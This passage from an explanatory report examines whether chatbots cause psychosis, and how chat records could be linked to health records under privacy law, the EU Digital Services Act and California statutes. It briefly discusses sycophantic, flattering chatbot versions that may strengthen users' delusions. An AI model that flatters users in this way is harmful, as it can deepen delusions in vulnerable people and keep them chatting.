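The most alarming stories concern people with no psychiatric history. The chatbot may have caused an illness they would not otherwise have had, or they may already have had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed. Au Yeung and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no previous mental health problems.

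The phrase "no history" can cover several situations. Someone may have been treated for another mental illness but never have been psychotic, as was apparently true of most of the first-episode patients in Tennessee. Someone else may have had symptoms but never seen a doctor. An 18-year-old may have no history because most serious mental illness begins later.

Accounts of these cases often leave out psychiatric history because nobody asked about it. In the Human Line Project's accounts, 52 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves reported a psychiatric diagnosis, while relatives and friends reported one for only eight of the 90 people they described. If both groups had the same rate, about 49 of those 90 would have had a diagnosis, and a journalist who relied on what relatives volunteered would wrongly describe many of them as previously well.

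The evidence that chatbots cause new illness includes the six people in Alexander's survey with no known risk factor and the three catalyst cases in Tennessee. *Lost in Delusion* also records that the autistic man with the 1,400 messages had no previous psychiatric incidents. But an ordinary first episode can also happen to someone whose friends and doctors had noticed nothing wrong, so we would expect to see these cases whether or not chatbots cause new illness.

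The evidence for undetected vulnerability is also indirect. Buck and Maheux's survey suggests that distressing unusual experiences are common among young adults, and most people who have them will never be diagnosed with psychosis. Some early symptoms go unrecognised until later. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old who was already psychotic when he began using a chatbot heavily, but who had previously seen only a school counsellor for social anxiety. If he had started using the chatbot a few months earlier, it could easily have appeared to have caused psychosis in a healthy teenager.

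Under the stress-vulnerability model, a chatbot could still have contributed to psychosis in someone with a hidden vulnerability. Researchers could compare family histories to test whether patients with chatbot-linked psychosis are as vulnerable as other patients. Suppose that 10% of ordinary first-episode patients have a parent or sibling with psychosis, compared with 2% of the general population. If 10% of patients with a chatbot-linked first episode also did, their family risk would match that of ordinary patients. If only 6% did, up to half of them might have no unusual family risk. The researchers would have to ask every first-episode patient about both chatbot use and family history, because a family with no history of psychosis is more likely to blame the chatbot.

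## Linking chat records to health outcomes

Chatbot companies have records of how much people use each account, and health services have records of which patients have become psychotic. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have linked these records for a large group of users. Such a study could count first episodes of psychosis among both heavy and light users, without relying on a doctor, relative or journalist to suspect the chatbot.

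The clearest call for linking chat records to health outcomes comes from *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article by Hamilton Morrin, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and three colleagues. They want clinicians to report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and ideally link these to hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes in medication and self-harm. They write that this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes", but that would also require enrolling users who stay well.

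Østergaard's earlier research agenda, as Aarhus University describes it, called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. It did not include linking chat records to health outcomes. The experiments he proposed might explain how a chatbot strengthens a belief, but they would not show how many people fall ill. He is "quite certain that there is a causal relationship" but considers his own opinion uninteresting until someone tests it.

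A smaller study may happen sooner. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, and UCSF (2026) expected the work to begin later that year. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. All the participants will already have a mental illness, so the study can't show whether chatbot users fall ill more often than other people.

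### How many people a study needs

Researchers who follow two groups of equal size for a year can estimate how many people they need in each:

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates of first episodes in the two groups, and 7.85 again corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table is based on the assumption that light users have the average rate of 26.6 per 100,000.

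| Effect of heavy use | Extra cases per 100,000 a year | People in each group | First episodes, light and heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate | 26.6 | 89,000 | 24 and 47 |
| Raises it by 50% | 13.3 | 295,000 | 78 and 118 |
| Raises it by 10% | 2.7 | 6.2 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| Adds one case per 100,000 | 1 | 42.5 million | 11,300 and 11,700 |

The study in the last row would need 85 million people. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI has usage data on that scale, but it doesn't know which users have a diagnosis. National health registers record diagnoses but not chatbot use.

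If a country of six million people, about the size of Denmark, also recorded chatbot use in its national register, and one person in ten was a heavy user, the register would cover 600,000 heavy users and 5.4 million others. With such a large comparison group, researchers could detect a 50% rise from about 190,000 person-years of heavy use, which would take four months to accumulate. Detecting one extra case per 100,000 would require 24 million person-years, which would take 40 years. Researchers could detect an effect that small only with data from a very large platform or several national registers combined.

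### Comparing heavy and light users

The simplest design groups people by how long they chat and counts first episodes in each group. Reverse causation can make the results misleading, because heavy chatting could be a symptom of an episode. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and he points out that the showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause.

Among a million users, a tenth of them heavy, about 266 would have a first episode of psychosis during the year even if chatbots were harmless. Of these, 27 would have been heavy users all along. If half of the other 239 started chatting heavily as they fell ill, a study that measured use at diagnosis would record 146 cases among heavy users and 120 among everyone else, so heavy users would appear to have 11 times the risk.

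Researchers can reduce this error by classifying people according to their use a year before diagnosis, when fewer of them were already ill. But this would miss any harm that happens quickly. Ms. A, the woman who looked for her dead brother, became delusional within days, so records from a year earlier would not cover that period. If a link between chatting and illness disappears when researchers look further back, they can't tell whether the chatting was an early symptom or a fast-acting cause.

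Loneliness or lost sleep could confound the link even if the chatbot use came before the psychosis. Health registers contain little about either, although message times show roughly how often users were awake at night. Researchers could also compare these users with people who spend equally long nights playing video games or using the same chatbot to write software. If those people become psychotic just as often, lost sleep is a better explanation than anything the chatbot wrote.

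A hospital can make a similar comparison with far fewer people by starting from its patients. In the earlier example, 20% of first-episode patients had been heavy users before their symptoms, compared with 10% of people without psychosis. A study with about 200 people in each group could detect that difference. If heavy use raised the odds of illness by only 50%, the study would need about 900 in each. This design has the same problems of reverse causation and confounding, but it is affordable. With dated chat logs, researchers also would not have to rely on patients' memories.

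### Comparing a person's heavy and light periods

Another design includes only people who fell ill and compares when their episodes began with when they used chatbots heavily. Suppose periods of heavy use make up a quarter of the time these people were under observation. About a quarter of their episodes should begin in those periods if heavy use has no effect, and a third if it raises the risk by half. Researchers would need about 220 patients to detect this difference reliably. The services in South London saw 535 first episodes in 2023/24, so they could find enough patients in a year if two in five took part and had suitable chat logs.

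A self-controlled design compares each patient only with themselves, which removes the influence of genes, sex, childhood and anything else that stays the same. Factors that change from month to month, such as sleep, drug use and grief, can still bias the result. If a man loses his job in March, starts chatting with a chatbot all night and becomes psychotic in April, researchers could mistake the effects of losing his job for effects of the chatbot.

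Reverse causation is an even greater danger here, because if an illness makes people chat more, its onset will always fall close to a period of heavy use. If clinicians read the logs to date the first delusion, they will have far more chances to notice a strange belief on a day with 500 messages than on a day with five. The first symptom they find will therefore tend to fall in a period of heavy use, even if the person had already been ill for weeks.

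### When a company releases or withdraws a model

Researchers can avoid most reverse causation by comparing everyone who could use a newly released model with similar people who couldn't yet, because one person's illness doesn't affect when a company releases a model. The problem returns if they compare people who chose the new model with people who didn't, because users who are already infatuated with a chatbot may choose differently.

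Other changes around the same time can confound a comparison of health outcomes before and after a chatbot update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, so a simple comparison of March with May could not separate their effects. News stories about delusional users followed soon after and may have led more families to consult a doctor.

Releasing a model to some people earlier than others would help researchers estimate its effect. If first episodes of psychosis rose from 27 to 33 per 100,000 among people who received the model early, and from 27 to 29 over the same months among people still waiting for it, researchers could attribute four of the six extra cases to the model, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The gap between releases would have to be long enough to count patients who don't see a doctor until months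 after their symptoms start.

As in a national register, harm to a few heavy users is hard to detect in data on all users. If 1% of users are heavy users and a new model doubles their risk, a study of all users would need about 590 million people in each group. A study of only people who were already heavy users before the model's release would need 89,000 in each group.

The effects of withdrawing a model are harder to interpret. A fall in cases would suggest that the old model was harmful. But some users love a particular version, and losing it could bring on a crisis, as it may have done for the Florida man who believed OpenAI had killed "Juliet". Cases could therefore rise even after a company removed a dangerous model.

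### Randomised product changes

Companies routinely test changes by giving them to a random group of users. Random assignment deals with both confounding and reverse causation, because neither insomnia nor early psychosis can influence which version someone gets. Both problems can return if researchers exclude people who quit. For example, if delusional users leave a less flattering version for a rival chatbot, excluding them will make that version look safer than it is.

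A company could run a trial of a chatbot version that it expects to be safer, such as one that disagrees more readily or suggests a break at three in the morning. Giving people a more sycophantic version to see how many become psychotic would be unethical. If heavy users had a rate of psychosis of 53.2 per 100,000 and the safer version halved it, the trial would need 89,000 heavy users in each group to detect the difference. OpenAI could find them easily, since 1% of a billion users is ten million, but it would still need health records to learn who had become ill.

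Such a trial shows only whether one version is safer than another. If both versions add the same number of cases, it will show no difference.

Researchers can run much smaller experiments if they measure something other than illness. Morrin's team suggest supervised studies that vary a chatbot's sycophancy or how it ends a troubling conversation. Participants would report how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how much they want to continue chatting. A study with about 400 people in each group could detect a small average difference (a fifth of a standard deviation). But becoming slightly more certain of an opinion is very different from developing psychosis, and nobody yet knows whether the chatbot versions that cause such shifts in healthy volunteers also make more people ill.

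### Obstacles to matching the records

To link chats to medical records, researchers must know who wrote the messages. Some people use chatbots without logging in, share an account with their family, sign up under an invented name or talk to several chatbots. If researchers attached one heavy user in five to the wrong medical record, a true rise of 50% would appear as a rise of 40%, and they would need about 443,000 people in each group to detect it instead of 295,000.

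Deleted chats can cause a worse error, because people don't delete at random. Someone who recovers from a delusion may erase the conversations out of shame, and would then look like a light user who fell ill by coincidence.

European data protection law treats health information as a special category, which organisations may process only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent, or scientific research that has a basis in law and proper safeguards. A company's guess that a user is psychotic probably counts as health information too, even if the guess is wrong. Chat logs also contain details about relatives, colleagues and former partners who never agreed to the use of their information.

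If researchers had to ask for consent and one user in 50 agreed, they would have to invite about 30 million people to enrol the 590,000 they need to detect a 50% rise. Asking for consent also affects who takes part. People who are beginning to feel watched have a reason to refuse, and someone in an acute episode may be unable to give valid consent. The study would lose cases as a result. The comparison would still be fair if the people who later fall ill were equally reluctant in both groups, but the study would underestimate the risk if the heavy users among them were especially reluctant.

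Wrongly flagging users for psychosis can hurt them. One plausible set of error rates for OpenAI's weekly figures implied 400,000 false alarms among 560,000 flagged users. If a company passed such flags to doctors, insurers or employers, hundreds of thousands of healthy people could be suspected of psychosis. Diagnoses should therefore go from health services to the researchers, and a chatbot company's guesses should never enter anyone's medical record. Even a well-run study could distress some participants, such as a patient who believes that a machine is reporting on him, because it would put their chats and hospital notes in the same database.

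### Why privacy protections hide rare events

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. For every possible result,

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At an ε of 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105.

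A company can provide this guarantee by adding random noise to a count of people before publishing it. The usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at an ε of 0.1, regardless of the size of the count.

| True count | Range that contains 95% of published counts | Error, as a share of the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 to 40 | up to 300% |
| 100 | 70 to 130 | up to 30% |
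| 1,000 | 970 to 1,030 | up to 3% |
| 10,000 | 9,970 to 10,030 | up to 0.3% |

A true count of 10 would come out as zero or less about 18% of the time. A count of 10,000 would hardly change.

The noise can also hide a difference that a study would otherwise be large enough to detect. With 295,000 people in each group, the expected numbers of first episodes are 78 and 118. If researchers received only the two noisy counts, their chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to about 36%. With ten million people in each group, the same noise would have almost no effect.

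Repeated publication weakens privacy, because averaging many noisy counts can cancel out some of the noise. To publish a weekly count for a year with a total ε of 0.1, a company could most simply give each week an ε of about 0.002, which would add noise with a standard deviation of about 735 to each count. If the company instead allowed an ε of 1 for a single count, the standard deviation would be only about 1.4, but one person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7.

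Cruder protections have the same weakness. Anthropic's Clio discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and hospitals often withhold small counts. Similarly, Google wanted to leave most one-off searches out of the data it had to share with competitors, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. A search that only one person has typed may identify that person, but a researcher studying a rare illness may need that kind of record.

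### Ways round the problem

Researchers don't have to choose between noisy totals and everyone's private messages.

| Source of data | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | Whole conversations, and a chance to interview the people who wrote them | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Linkage with consent | Chatbot use and diagnoses for the same people, including those who stay well | Too few people may agree |
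| Secure research environment | Exact records, which researchers can analyse but not take away | Requires a legal basis and the company's cooperation |
| Published aggregate rates | Regular totals for all users, with no personal records | No diagnoses |

Asking participants to donate their chat records suits the hospital study of 900 patients and 900 other people. Users can download their own ChatGPT history, so researchers don't need the company's permission. Researchers would have to recruit healthy heavy users as carefully as they recruit patients. Moore and colleagues studied 19 logs without healthy heavy users for comparison, so their study reveals little about risk. Families can sometimes donate the records of people who have died.

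Researchers can link chat records to diagnoses without seeing anyone's name. The company and the health service each send names and dates of birth to an independent office, along with a random code for each person. The office matches the people and tells researchers only which codes belong together. The company then supplies weekly hours of use under its codes, and the health service supplies diagnoses under its own. The first comparison requires no message text, which protects participants' privacy and means researchers don't have to judge from a few sentences who sounds delusional.

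A secure research environment solves much of the noise problem. Researchers analyze the exact records there, and staff check each table before releasing it. Noise then has to be added only to a few final results instead of every weekly count, so each result can be more accurate for the same privacy. Morrin and his co-authors recommend using such environments for linked chats, collecting as little data as possible, and storing identifiers separately.

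Aggregate rates are the easiest of these to produce, and a company could publish them every month. They would be most useful for comparing models or spotting a sudden change worth studying properly.

### Access under EU law in December 2026

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function there, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year, including its effects on mental wellbeing. It will also have to undergo independent audits and share data with vetted researchers.

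These duties do not apply yet. The deadline is four months after the designation, at the end of December, which is the date given in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) likewise expect the duties to start in January 2027. Euronews gives the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation.

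It is also unclear whether the duties will cover the conversations that matter most. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and someone who talks to the chatbot all night about a secret mission may never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they acknowledge that this is unsettled.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see. Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data* explains that a Berlin court has confirmed researchers can sue for such data in the country where they are based. The ruling is useful for studying public posts on X, but almost all chats are private, so a linkage study would have to use Article 40(4), which covers non-public data.

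As of December 2026, nobody seems to have obtained data through Article 40(4), and no approval appears to be public. Researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, and regulators were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that regulators had not yet approved any, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Less than two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using such access to study Google, but they may have meant an application that was still pending.

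Applicants must work at a research institution, have no commercial interests, study a systemic risk to the EU, and have detailed plans for data protection and security. They need a separate application for each platform. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the system opened, and was rejected on 19 February. The application failed five of the seven conditions, including proof of independence and of adequate security. Later applicants can learn from such failures and from a guide published by Ireland's media regulator, which will decide on most requests to OpenAI.

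The Act can oblige OpenAI to reveal how people use ChatGPT, but health services hold the diagnoses. Even a successful applicant would need separate permission to link the two sets of data.

### Reporting under California law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship with a user. From 1 July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

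The first reports are more than six months away, and they will contain nothing about psychosis. Operators don't have to give the number of users, and the law limits the reports to the listed items, so readers won't know how many people the referrals represent. A company can also lower its referral total by showing the hotline number less often, which would make the company look safer even though its users would be at greater risk.

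An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. It required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. It also required independent audits, but the final law includes none of these requirements. A separate bill would have made operators report every message they judged to express a credible intent to harm oneself or others, but its author cancelled the final committee hearing in June 2026 (GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026)).

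California passed another law on children and chatbots, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", in September 2026. From July 2027, operators must keep some conversations that show a child's self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This will preserve evidence that might otherwise be lost, but audit reports sent to the state's attorney general will be confidential. An earlier draft would have let qualified researchers see anonymised and aggregated audit data, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law does not.

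### Should companies have to share?

The main argument for compelling chatbot companies to share their data is that nobody else has it. Hospitals can ask patients about chatbots, but only the companies know how millions of healthy people use them and which accounts received which model on which day. Companies also have little reason to publish bad news voluntarily, and OpenAI does not appear to have updated its October 2025 estimate for psychosis and mania.

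Regulators have forced companies to run safety studies and share data before. The US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to run the EAGLES trial after years of alarming reports about varenicline. In July 2026 the EU specified how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including some chatbot companies, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). If regulators can require data sharing to promote competition, they can reasonably consider requiring it for public health. But chats are often more revealing than searches, and regulators designed the Google rules for data that can't be traced to a person, whereas a linkage study has to trace chats to a person at least once to match them with health records.

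Privacy is the best argument against legally requiring companies to hand over chat records. People have told chatbots things they have told nobody else, and most did not expect a researcher to read them. If users learned of such a law, some who are suicidal might stop talking about suicide, and others might switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where researchers could not study their chats and companies could not apply safeguards. Hackers would also try to steal a database of intimate chats and psychiatric diagnoses, and lawyers would seek records from it for divorce cases.

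Industry opponents of SB 1119 also objected to the burden, the overlap with SB 243 and the expense for start-ups, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. The expense matters less if a rule covers only the largest platforms, which are the only ones with enough users to detect a small effect. Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for harm, because they can avoid publishing an alarming percentage by never running a classifier. A law would have to specify what companies measure and let outsiders check the measurements.

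These objections apply much more strongly to handing over conversations than to publishing totals. Regular figures on heavy use and signs of illness, with error rates and the dates of model changes, would reveal very little about any one person. Regulators could also require companies to supply weekly hours of use for people who have agreed to a linkage study. Forcing companies to release transcripts without users' consent would be far harder to justify, and a first comparison of heavy and light users doesn't need transcripts.
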